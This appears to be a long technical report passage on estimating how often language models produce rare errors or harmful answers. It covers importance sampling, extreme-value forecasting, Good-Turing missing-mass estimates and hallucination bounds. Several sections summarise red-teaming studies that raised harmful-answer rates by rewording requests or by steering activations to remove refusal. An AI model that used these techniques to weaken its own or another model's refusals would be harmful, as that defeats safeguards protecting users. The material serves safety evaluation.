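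Butler and Finelli tested whether a record of bug fixes can show how few errors remain. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to below 0.1% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

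Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing has diminishing returns because it tends to find the most frequent faults first, and fixing them leaves the rare ones. In the command and control system they analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

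A repair can also introduce a new fault, which weakens any evidence gathered before it. This matters for language models because the weights that store one item also help store others. If developers retrain a model to correct one claim, their million clean traces all come from the old weights, and they can't assume that the retrained model would do as well.

Comparing independent programs gets around the problem only if their failures are unrelated. In that case, two programs that each fail once in a million inputs would fail together only once in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested whether failures are unrelated, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than unrelated failures would predict. Two language models trained on much the same text probably share mistakes as well,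 so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

Two decades on, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still thought that some requirements were too strict for anyone to demonstrate before a system entered service. They said they had never set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do. Cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible, so more of the doubt, they wrote, was now about whether the test equipment and the checker could be trusted. A developer who generates 3 billion traces will have the same doubt about the equipment and the checker.

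### Rare questions and rare answers

The trigger probability is an average over inputs. If D(x) is the share of the query distribution that input x makes up, and p(x) is the chance that one output for x shows the error, then p is the sum over all inputs:

p = Σ D(x) × p(x)

Very different errors can therefore have the same p. A model may assert a false belief whenever it is asked about a certain subject, but only one prompt in a million concerns that subject, so the error is rare over inputs. Another error may be rare over outputs, meaning that it can occur on any prompt but appears only once in a million outputs. A million answers to one prompt would have a 63% chance of exposing this second error, but they would expose the false belief only if the prompt concerned that subject.

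A test can therefore be small even when it produces many outputs. Someone who samples 10,000 answers to each of 100 prompts has a million outputs but only 100 draws from the query distribution. If none of the outputs contains the error, then by the rule of three, up to about 3% of prompts could still trigger it every time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how rare harmful answers are among a model's outputs for the same request. They put 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a fraudulent email, to five models trained to refuse them. For each request, they sampled one answer from each model at temperature 0, then 10,000 at temperature 1. A language model trained as a judge classified the answers as harmful or not. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

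| Model | One answer at temperature 0 | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For most of the requests, then, Llama-3.1-8B could give a harmful answer that a single try didn't show. Some of the flagged answers may be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would, over 10,000 answers per request, flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. But the judge used here flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If it is equally prone to false alarms with every model, false alarms can account for at most about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

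Repeated sampling for harmful answers reveals occasional failures to refuse rather than false beliefs, since a model that refuses a request may know the answer. Angell and colleagues came closer to factual error with 20 leading questions designed to elicit invented facts. One asks about the mating habits of the fictional Pacific tree octopus. In one sampled answer, Llama-3.1-8B reported finding no reliable information about it, but in another it described the octopus as a small to medium-sized species of the Indo-Pacific. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer for coherence and for invention. The researchers tested flattery with 20 other questions, and both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B invented facts much more often than they flattered the user.

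These results show that a model can invent a fact in one answer and decline to in the next. Angell and colleagues chose leading questions because a typical harmless prompt would almost never produce an invented fact in a sample of practical size, so the results are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. By contrast, a false belief that the model asserts consistently would appear in nearly every answer to the right question and in no answer to any other.

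Rewording a request often mattered more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. When the request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had a 1.3 in 10 million chance of giving a harmful answer. When a rewording asked for "the leading method" of doing much the same thing, they estimated 28%. At those rates, ten answers to the rewording would have a 96% chance of including a harmful one, compared with about 12% for a million answers to the original.

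Such tiny probabilities are hard to verify, but the researchers checked the high ones by plain sampling. On a subset of 100 requests, they drew 100 answers to each original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% when they were reworded. For a tester with a fixed number of samples, this favours spreading them over many wordings instead of using them all on one.

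### Making a rare answer common

Most of the probabilities in that rewording experiment are too small to measure by counting harmful answers. Angell and colleagues estimated them with importance sampling, an established technique for rare events. They altered the model so that it produced harmful answers much more often, sampled from the altered model, and corrected the estimates for the alteration.

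The correction is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every text it could write: the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a given prompt, let P(x) be the probability that the original model writes answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer shows the error and 0 if it doesn't. After drawing k answers x₁ to xₖ from the altered model, the estimate of the original model's error probability is:

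(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Each erroneous answer counts for less than one sighting, in proportion to how much more likely the alteration made it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can express the false claim about medicines A and B in two ways. It writes "yes, safe" with probability 0.00006 and "no known interaction" with probability 0.00004, so the true total is 1 in 10,000. The altered model writes them with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 75 will have the first wording and 25 the second. Each "yes, safe" counts for 0.00006 / 0.15 = 0.0004, and each "no known interaction" for 0.00004 / 0.05 = 0.0008. The sum is 75 × 0.0004 + 25 × 0.0008 = 0.05, and dividing it by 500 gives the true total of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

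The estimate would typically be off by about 10%. Plain sampling would need about a million answers to be as precise, and 500 plain answers would most likely contain no error at all. The reduction is smaller in practice because real answers come in many wordings with very uneven weights. Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

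They altered the model with activation steering, which changes a model's internal states while it writes. They averaged the states for 128 harmful prompts and for 128 harmless ones, and used the difference as a direction associated with refusal. Removing part of that direction makes the model refuse less often. For invented facts, they added the difference between the states for answers that showed this tendency and the states for answers that did not. They also kept the altered model close to the original, for example by letting the original take over after the opening tokens, because if the two models differ too much, a few answers with huge weights can dominate the estimate.

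This method requires the model's weights, so anyone with only black-box access can't use it. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only the ability to write the opening of the model's answer and see its token probabilities. If the altered model rarely produces some form of the error that the original produces more readily, the sample will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. Researchers can steer a model away from refusal or towards invention because they can collect examples of each, but they can't collect examples of a false belief that has never appeared.

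### Estimating probabilities of one in a billion

Importance sampling can also search over inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, used it this way in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The paper set out the problem of low probability estimation, which is to estimate how often a model shows a specified behaviour on a specified distribution of inputs when the behaviour is too rare for plain sampling to find.

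Wu and Hilton used three very small models, with one, two and four layers. (A layer is one stage of a network's computation, and large models have dozens.) The inputs were strings of random tokens in eight styles, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The behaviour they measured was the model ranking one particular token as the most probable continuation. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) inputs of each style to learn the true probabilities. They then picked target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 and allowed each estimation method 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls. With that many plain samples, an event with a probability of one in a million would have only about a 6% chance of appearing at least once.

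The importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the model more likely to produce the target token, then correct for having favoured those inputs. Activation extrapolation does not need to find such an input. It records the model's internal states on ordinary inputs and uses their spread to estimate how often a state would fall in the region that produces the target. The best version splits each recorded state into two parts and combines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of those would produce the target. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

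Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when a triggering input is too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly work backwards from. Finding an input that gives one chosen code is practically impossible, but its probability is easy to estimate because all codes are about equally likely. With a method like extrapolation, researchers might, in principle, learn that a model would sometimes call two medicines safe together before anyone had found the prompt that makes it do so. Other researchers have tried to calculate such probabilities from a network's structure, without any samples.

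Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero because it had found no triggering input. A developer could easily mistake that zero for evidence that the error never occurs. Extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the targets' probability, especially for the rarest ones.

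Their own method breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event is as likely as nine successive steps that each succeed one time in ten. The program starts with a population of internal states and discards those furthest from producing the target. It replaces them with slightly changed copies of the rest, and repeats this until some states reach the target. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round. On average, the estimates were closer to the truth than those from extrapolation, but they scattered more widely from one target to another.

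Parulekar and Liu's method usually performed better when they penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older extrapolation method could perform better because it tended to overestimate. Overestimating may be preferable for latent errors that could harm people.

Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety guarantee. Some of the internal states their program reaches may not correspond to any text a user could type. Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain for the rarest events, since an event with a probability of one in a billion happens only about four times in 4.3 billion trials. A four-layer model that continues random tokens also differs greatly from a commercial model advising a pharmacist.

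### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, worked with full-sized models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They asked what a small test can say about a much larger deployment. For each test prompt they measured the probability p(x) that the model shows a specified behaviour, even when no sampled answer had shown it. If a deployment then receives n prompts and gives one answer to each, the chance of at least one occurrence is:

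1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

This is the formula from the start of the section, with a separate probability for each prompt. Much of the risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, and a larger deployment will meet worse ones than the test did. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. They assume that for large n:

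ln(1 / Q(n)) = C × n^(−k)

They find the constants C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the one-in-100 level is 1 in a million and the one-in-1,000 level is 1 in 10,000. Measured in powers of ten, the rarity drops from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies that number by two-thirds. At 10,000 prompts it would be 2.67, a probability of about 1 in 460. At 100,000 it would be 1.78, or about 1 in 60. A behaviour that looked negligible in the test would be easy to produce with the worst prompt in a large deployment.

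Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts per substance. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts.

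To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence for each substance. A model could give the same instructions in many other words, so this probability understates the real risk. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers per prompt and checked each one for a telltale keyword. They predicted whether the worst prompt would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers, and were right 75% of the time. This version works with black-box access but needs a great many samples.

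Importance sampling can give better probabilities for such forecasts. Angell and colleagues used it on their reworded requests and accurately predicted the highest risks among 70% of them from the other 30%. They split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. Predicting a model's responses to entirely new requests is harder.

The forecast could fail completely for a false belief about a single pair of medicines, A and B. It assumes that the probabilities of error for the worst test prompts lie on the same smooth curve as those for even worse prompts that come later. If each of 1,000 test prompts mentions only one of the two medicines, the chance that the model volunteers the false claim about the pair might be close to zero every time. That chance might then jump to 40% on the first prompt about both, and the forecast could not have predicted this from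 the ten highest probabilities in the test.

### What the estimates need in advance

To use any of these methods, someone must first specify the target behaviour, such as a harmful answer, an invented fact or a particular token. For mistaken knowledge, most of the difficulty is in knowing precisely what to look for. Once a tester suspects the claim about A and B, each prompt about it has a one in five chance of revealing the error, so 14 prompts give a 95% chance of finding it. Waiting for it in ordinary use would take 15 million outputs. The tester could even ask 14 times about each of the 1,999,000 possible pairs of 2,000 medicines, which would take 28 million outputs. That is feasible only because people already know that pairs of medicines can interact, and a tester has no such list to check for a false belief of unknown form.

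A broader target avoids the need to guess the error. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to define a behaviour such as "writes buggy code", and "states something false" would work the same way. But the estimate would then depend on the second model detecting the error. It would also cover all false statements together, so common mistakes would hide a claim that appears four times in 10 million outputs.

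The methods also need a query distribution that resembles real use. Wu and Hilton used random tokens, Angell and colleagues used harmful requests and leading questions, and Jones and colleagues had a model write their prompts. Jones and colleagues recommend building tests from past usage or a small trial release, but they acknowledge that users may change what they ask. Littlewood and Strigini also noted in 1993 that the same piece of ordinary software can be much more reliable for one user than for another. In a pharmacy's chatbot, one prompt in 1,000 might concern medicines A and B, instead of one in a million. The trigger probability would then be 4 in 10,000, more than a hundred times the upper bound that a million clean traces from general use would support.

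## What can a sample say about the errors it has not shown?

Developers can't search for an error nobody has thought of, but they can get some idea of how many remain by looking at how often the known ones recur in a sample. Few are likely to be missing if almost every error has come up many times, but there are probably many more if most have come up only once.

Ecologists call this the unseen-species problem. They use the animals caught so far to estimate how many species in the area have not been caught yet. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) describe the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour, puts it back, and does this n times. The missing mass is the chance that the next ball has a colour not yet drawn. For a language model, each occurrence of an error is a ball, and each distinct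 error, such as the claim that medicines A and B are safe together, is a colour.

### The Good-Turing estimate

The standard estimate of missing mass comes from code-breaking at Bletchley Park, where I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. Good published it in 1953:

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once, known as singletons, and n is the total number of observations.

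This works because a singleton's kind doesn't occur in the rest of the sample, so the observation would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. A share f₁/n of the observations would have been new in this sense, and about the same share of future observations should be. More formally, a kind with probability q has a chance of q(1 − q)ⁿ of staying absent for n draws and then appearing on the next. The sum of these chances over all kinds is both the expected missing mass after n draws and the expected share of singletons in n + 1 draws.

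Suppose checkers find 2,000 occurrences of errors in a million traces. Of the distinct errors, 300 occur once, 60 occur twice and 140 occur more often. The missing mass is 300 / 2,000, or 15%, so the next error has a 15% chance of being one the developers haven't seen. Only one trace in 500 contains an error, so the chance that the next trace shows a new one is 3 in 10,000.

The estimate is slightly biased, by at most about 2/n. Its random error is larger and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which for 2,000 observations is about 2 percentage points. A stricter guarantee, which Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) use in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, holds however common or rare the various kinds are. With probability at least 1 − α, the missing mass is no more than:

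f₁/n + √(3 ln(3/α) / n)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the second term is 8 percentage points, so the missing mass in the example is at most 23%. This bound covers all the unseen errors together, unlike the 3/n bound, which applies to one error or class of errors named in advance.

### From a share to a number

A missing mass of 15% doesn't mean that 15% of the distinct errors are missing. It means that the missing ones account for 15% of occurrences, and rare errors can be very numerous without occurring often. A formula named after the statistician Anne Chao gives a lower bound on their number, using f₂, the number of kinds that occurred exactly twice:

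unseen kinds ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

In the example this is 300² / (2 × 60), or 750 unseen errors, compared with 500 seen ones.

The bound works because the ratio of singletons to pairs indicates how rare the rare kinds are. Suppose all the rare errors are equally common, and each is expected to occur λ times in a sample of this size. Then there should be λ/2 pairs for every singleton, and λ singletons for every error that doesn't occur. With 60 pairs and 300 singletons, λ is 0.4, which gives an estimate of 300 / 0.4 = 750 unseen errors. If some errors are rarer than others, the expected number of unseen errors is higher than the formula gives.

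There is no matching upper bound. The same counts could arise if most of the errors seen once came from a pool of more than 100,000 errors, each responsible for a millionth of all occurrences, and the errors seen twice came from a small number of more common ones.

The share of probability mass still unseen is different from the number of kinds still unseen. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies these statistics to the different answers a model gives to a question. It includes a conversion that estimates the total number of kinds by dividing the number seen by the share of probability mass they cover. For the invented errors this gives 500 / 0.85 = 588, so only 88 would be missing. The conversion is reasonable if the unseen kinds are about as common as the seen ones, but here it gives less than an eighth of Chao's minimum.

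### How much would repair help?

Developers can also use missing mass to predict what they would gain by repairing every error they found. If they could correct each one perfectly without affecting anything else, the remaining failures would all come from errors that the sample didn't show. In the example, repair would remove about 85% of failures and leave about 15%.

The gain can be much smaller. Suppose a model has a million errors, each with a trigger probability of 1 in 10 million. Together they produce an average of one error per ten traces. In a million traces, each error has a 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, chance of appearing, so the developers would find about 95,000 of them. Correcting all 95,000 would lower the failure rate by only 9.5%, from 10 errors per 100 traces to about 9. Halving the failure rate would take about 7 million traces. The developers would at least have a warning, because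 about 90,000 of the 100,000 error occurrences would be singletons, giving an estimated missing mass of about 90%.

A low missing mass means that unseen errors cause a small share of failures, but the number of unseen errors can still be large. Suppose a model has 1,000 common errors, each with a trigger probability of 1 in 10,000, and a million rare ones, each with a trigger probability of 1 in a billion. In a million traces, each common error would appear about 100 times, and about 1,000 of the rare ones would appear once. The missing mass would be 1%, so fixing every error seen would remove 99% of failures. But about 999,000 errors would remain, and at a billion uses a day, each would occur about once a day. Missing mass also weights errors by frequency and ignores harm, so a dangerous claim about two medicines counts the same as an equally rare mistake about a museum's opening year.

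### What counts as one kind of error

The counts depend on how finely someone sorts the errors. If two wordings of the same false claim count as different errors, there will be too many singletons and the estimate will be too high. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a computer grouped sampled items by the words they shared. Under a strict matching rule, nearly every item counted as its own kind, so the estimated chance that the next item would be new stayed near 100% no matter how many had been collected. Sorting too coarsely makes the estimate too low. If all mistakes about drug interactions count as one kind, a single example makes the whole group count as seen, including the claim about A and B.

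A wrong date that a model picks at random may never recur, so it counts as a singleton and raises the estimate of unseen errors. A correct statement that a checker wrongly flags can have the same effect. Testers can reduce both effects by asking about each singleton again in different words before they count it.

The formula also assumes that observations are independent, which is often untrue of text. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* tested the estimate on a million words and found deviations, probably because language is "clumpy", meaning that a phrase that has just occurred is more likely to occur again. A mistaken claim can recur within a reasoning trace for the same reason, so it makes sense to count each error once per trace. In a more recent test on text, *Forking* (2026) found that the estimate tracked how novelty changed with frequency but underestimated the overall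 level of novelty.

Lee and Böhme found a formula with far less bias, but its results varied too much from sample to sample to be useful. They then used a search program to find a formula suited to each sample, which cut the average squared error by about a fifth. The gain is modest, and the method doesn't help with sorting or independence.

Missing mass can also guide the choice of which questions to repeat. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, by Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, estimates it separately for each prompt, using only black-box access. The method keeps sampling answers to a prompt while each new sample still lowers the missing mass appreciably. It can also add the label "everything else" to the list of possible answers, to allow for a correct answer that hasn't appeared. This suits questions to which a model gives varied answers. But if a model asserts the same false belief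 every time, the missing mass for that prompt falls to almost nothing after a few samples, and the method tends to stop sampling.

### Counting the theorems a model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied this kind of statistics to a model's knowledge. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times. For theorems, Li and colleagues requested a list of 20 names 30,000 times, and for human diseases a list of 50 names 3,000 times, always at temperature 1.
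2. Discard wrong or invented items. A theorem had to appear in Wikipedia or one of two mathematical databases, and a disease had to match an entry in the Disease Ontology, a standard catalogue.
3. Merge different names for the same thing, such as "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem".
4. Count how many items occurred once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Estimate how many new items would appear if the questioning continued for t times as long again, and add them to those already seen.

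Without smoothing, the estimate in the last step is:

t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

For a sample twice as large, t is 1 and the formula is f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − …. For larger t, the estimate becomes erratic because the powers of t magnify every chance fluctuation in the counts, as *UCS* (2026) explains. At t = 100, one more item seen exactly twice would lower the estimate by 10,000. KnowSum therefore uses a smoothed version, which statisticians first developed to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew. It ignores items seen more than k times, where k is 6, 8 or 10, and multiplies the term for items seen s times by the probability of at least s successes in k trials that each succeed with probability 1/(t + 1).

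Li and colleagues set t to 100 and tested nine models. These are some of their results:

| Model | Theorems seen | Theorems estimated in total | Diseases seen | Diseases estimated in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama-3-3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Mistral-7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
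| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |

By these figures, the samples included 59% of the theorems GPT-4o could name and only 23% of the diseases Llama-3-70B could name. GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total because more of its theorems were rare in the sample.

### How far to trust the totals

Li and colleagues checked their method by hiding part of the data and predicting how many new items the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times the size of the visible part. The published totals extrapolate to 100 times the original sample, a range that none of the checks covered.

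They chose t = 100 because the estimates grew little beyond about t = 80. But the formula levels off for any data. With k = 8 and t = 100, it multiplies the number of singletons by about 7.7, the number of pairs by −26, the number of triples by 52 and so on. As t increases further, these multipliers approach 8, −28 and 56. The levelling off therefore doesn't show that the model is running out of theorems.

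Large multipliers with alternating signs also make the totals sensitive to small changes in the counts. If one more item had occurred twice instead of once, the estimate would drop by about 34. Some of the totals also contradict each other. For Mistral-7B, Li and colleagues estimated 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 human diseases of all kinds, which should include the first group. For DeepSeek-V3, they estimated 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical concepts of all kinds, including theorems.

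For diseases, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated total equals the number seen, but this doesn't show that 3,000 repetitions of one request brought out every disease the model could name. The positive and negative terms in the estimate may have cancelled out, and the estimate applies only to what this prompt would elicit. A model might describe a rare disease correctly when asked about it but never include it in a list of 50. When Li and colleagues gave clearer instructions and asked for more names at a time, both the number seen and the estimated total rose, although the model's weights were the same.

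KnowSum seems to measure, to a large extent, how varied a model's answers are. DeepSeek-V3 has about 200 times as many weights as Llama-3-3B, but its estimated number of theorems is less than a fifth as high. DeepSeek-V3's lists were highly repetitive, and nearly all 30,000 included the Pythagorean theorem. In 1,000 attempts each at inventing a dream job for a language model, DeepSeek-V3 produced seven distinct jobs and Llama-3-3B produced 770. DeepSeek-V3 did much better when the questions varied. Across 340 biomedical questions, its searches found documents covering more relevant topics than any other model's searches did.

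KnowSum's most important limitation for studying hidden errors is its second step, which discards wrong items before counting. Its totals therefore estimate only unseen correct knowledge. A developer could apply the same statistics to the discarded items, but it would be harder to tell which ones were duplicates, because two versions of a false claim don't lead to the same web page the way two names for a real theorem do.

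### A forecast that later samples tested

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had already used similar statistics in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) to estimate how much training text a model can repeat word for word. They later sampled far more text, so they could test the method by comparing its forecast with the result. They prompted models with random five-token pieces of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each model, and counted the distinct 50-token strings that matched the training data exactly. GPT-Neo 6B, which has six billion weights and public training data, produced 591,475 such strings.

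To estimate how many more memorised passages there were, they first considered a method for counting fish in a lake. A researcher catches and marks N fish, releases them, and later catches K fish, of which L are marked. The estimated number of fish is N × K / L. The method assumes every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model produces some memorised passages far more often than others. A second sample would therefore repeat many of the common passages, and the estimate would be much too low.

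Nasr and colleagues instead applied Good-Turing repeatedly. They estimated the chance that the next memorised string would be new, used it to simulate one draw, updated the counts and repeated the process. For GPT-Neo 6B, this method predicted about 3.6 million distinct strings. When they generated 500 times as much text, they found more than 30 million, over eight times the forecast. Other methods, including Chao's, had given even lower estimates.

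The forecast also ranked two models in the wrong order. After a billion tokens, the smaller Pythia 1.4B had produced more memorised strings than GPT-Neo 6B, and its forecast was also higher, at 4.4 million. With much more sampling, Pythia began to repeat strings and GPT-Neo overtook it. Such estimates are best read as minimums, particularly when the sample is small compared with the population it represents.

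Later work has mostly moved away from estimating totals. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) measures how many queries are needed to reach a chosen probability of producing a particular known passage. Its control was the same test on emails from outside the training data. At one setting, Pythia 2.8B reproduced over 5% of its training emails but less than 1% of the others, even with a very large number of queries, so most of the training-email matches must come from memory. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that some other studies overstated extraction because their passages were short enough for a model to predict without having memorised them, and that tests need a matched comparison. Confirming a latent error requires similar care, because a false answer suggested by a leading question may not reflect anything the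 model has stored.

A model can encode facts that it can't recall. Similarly, it can contain memorised text that no one can extract, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) counts text as memorised if someone could reconstruct it by examining the model in any way.

### Facts that appear once in training

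Good-Turing also applies to the training text, which is a sample of the facts people write about. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses it to explain why models make things up even when their training text contains no mistakes. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday it gives only once, then by Good-Turing about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthday it never gives. Training rewards a model for being calibrated, which means assigning realistic probabilities, like a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on days of which 30% turn out wet. A calibrated model must therefore put about 20% of its probability for birthday statements on people whose birthdays are missing from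 the training text. But the model has no information about which dates are right, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

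Here s is the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For birthdays, E is 364. If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is 19% with a billion training examples but only 8% with a million, because the third term shrinks slowly as N grows.

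The bound applies to the overall error rate, and the singletons are mainly a way to estimate it. A model could memorise every birthday it had seen once and still make as many errors as the bound requires, on birthdays it had never seen. The bound also applies only to calibrated models. Later training often makes a model less calibrated, and a program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no such errors. The bound also doesn't cover false claims that the training text repeats, which a model can learn as firmly as true ones.

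Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models that choose each item based on the one before it. They trained these models on film facts and varied the singleton rate, the share of facts that appeared only once. As this rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The false share stayed below the singleton rate because the models also became less calibrated.

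They then trained small language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut T5-small's false statements by about 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about those examples and less likely to produce unfamiliar statements. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10%. So the link with singletons has some experimental support, but the effect of repetition depends on the model.

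Some of what a model says beyond its training text is true. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA, and tested them on results published after the models' training data ended. Models trained on data with more singletons made more correct discoveries. If half of the plausible new statements in a field are true, their theory predicts about one false statement for every discovery. So a checker can't reject every claim that is missing from the reference books, and the claims that are hardest to check are also the most likely to be wrong.

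Errors tend to be most common among the facts that samples cover least, because facts that writers seldom mention are harder for a model to learn, and users and testers probably seldom ask about them either. As an invented example, imagine that 90% of the claims in a model's traces concern 10,000 popular facts, and the model is wrong about 1% of these facts. The other 10% of claims concern 10 million obscure facts, and it is wrong about 30% of those. A sample of a million claims would include 9,000 errors about popular facts, all arising from the same 100 false beliefs, and 30,000 errors about obscure facts, nearly all different. If developers corrected every false belief they found in the sample, they would fix all 100 about popular facts but only about 1% of the 3 million about obscure ones, and the failure rate would fall by less than a quarter.

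## Why does an error appear in one context and not in another?

A prompt about the subject of an error may not bring the error out. The chance that the model uses the mistaken association on such a prompt, the factor u in the formula for the trigger probability, can differ greatly between two questions about the same subject. Most of the evidence on why it differs comes from correct facts, because researchers can take a fact from a known text and test which questions bring it out.

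### Encoding and recall

Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it stores but can't produce on demand. The test contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things. One fact comes from an article on the Scottish band Love and Money, and links the band to Bobby Paterson, the bassist who helped to form it. A language model wrote ten tasks for each fact:

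- Two tasks supply the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. One asks the model to continue the text, and the other ends with a question.
- Two direct questions follow the order of the article. They name the band and ask for the bassist, once in words close to the article's and once in everyday language.
- Two reverse questions name the bassist and ask for the band, in the same two styles.
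- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the direct and reverse questions with a list of possible answers.

The researchers put these tasks to 13 models, with reasoning on and off, and collected eight answers per task at temperature 1, about 4.5 million in all. The grade g(q) for a task q is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out answers too vague to judge. They then defined two terms:

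- A model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two tasks that supply the article's text, with reasoning off.
- A model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four open questions, direct and reverse.

Combining the two gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for three of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
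|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
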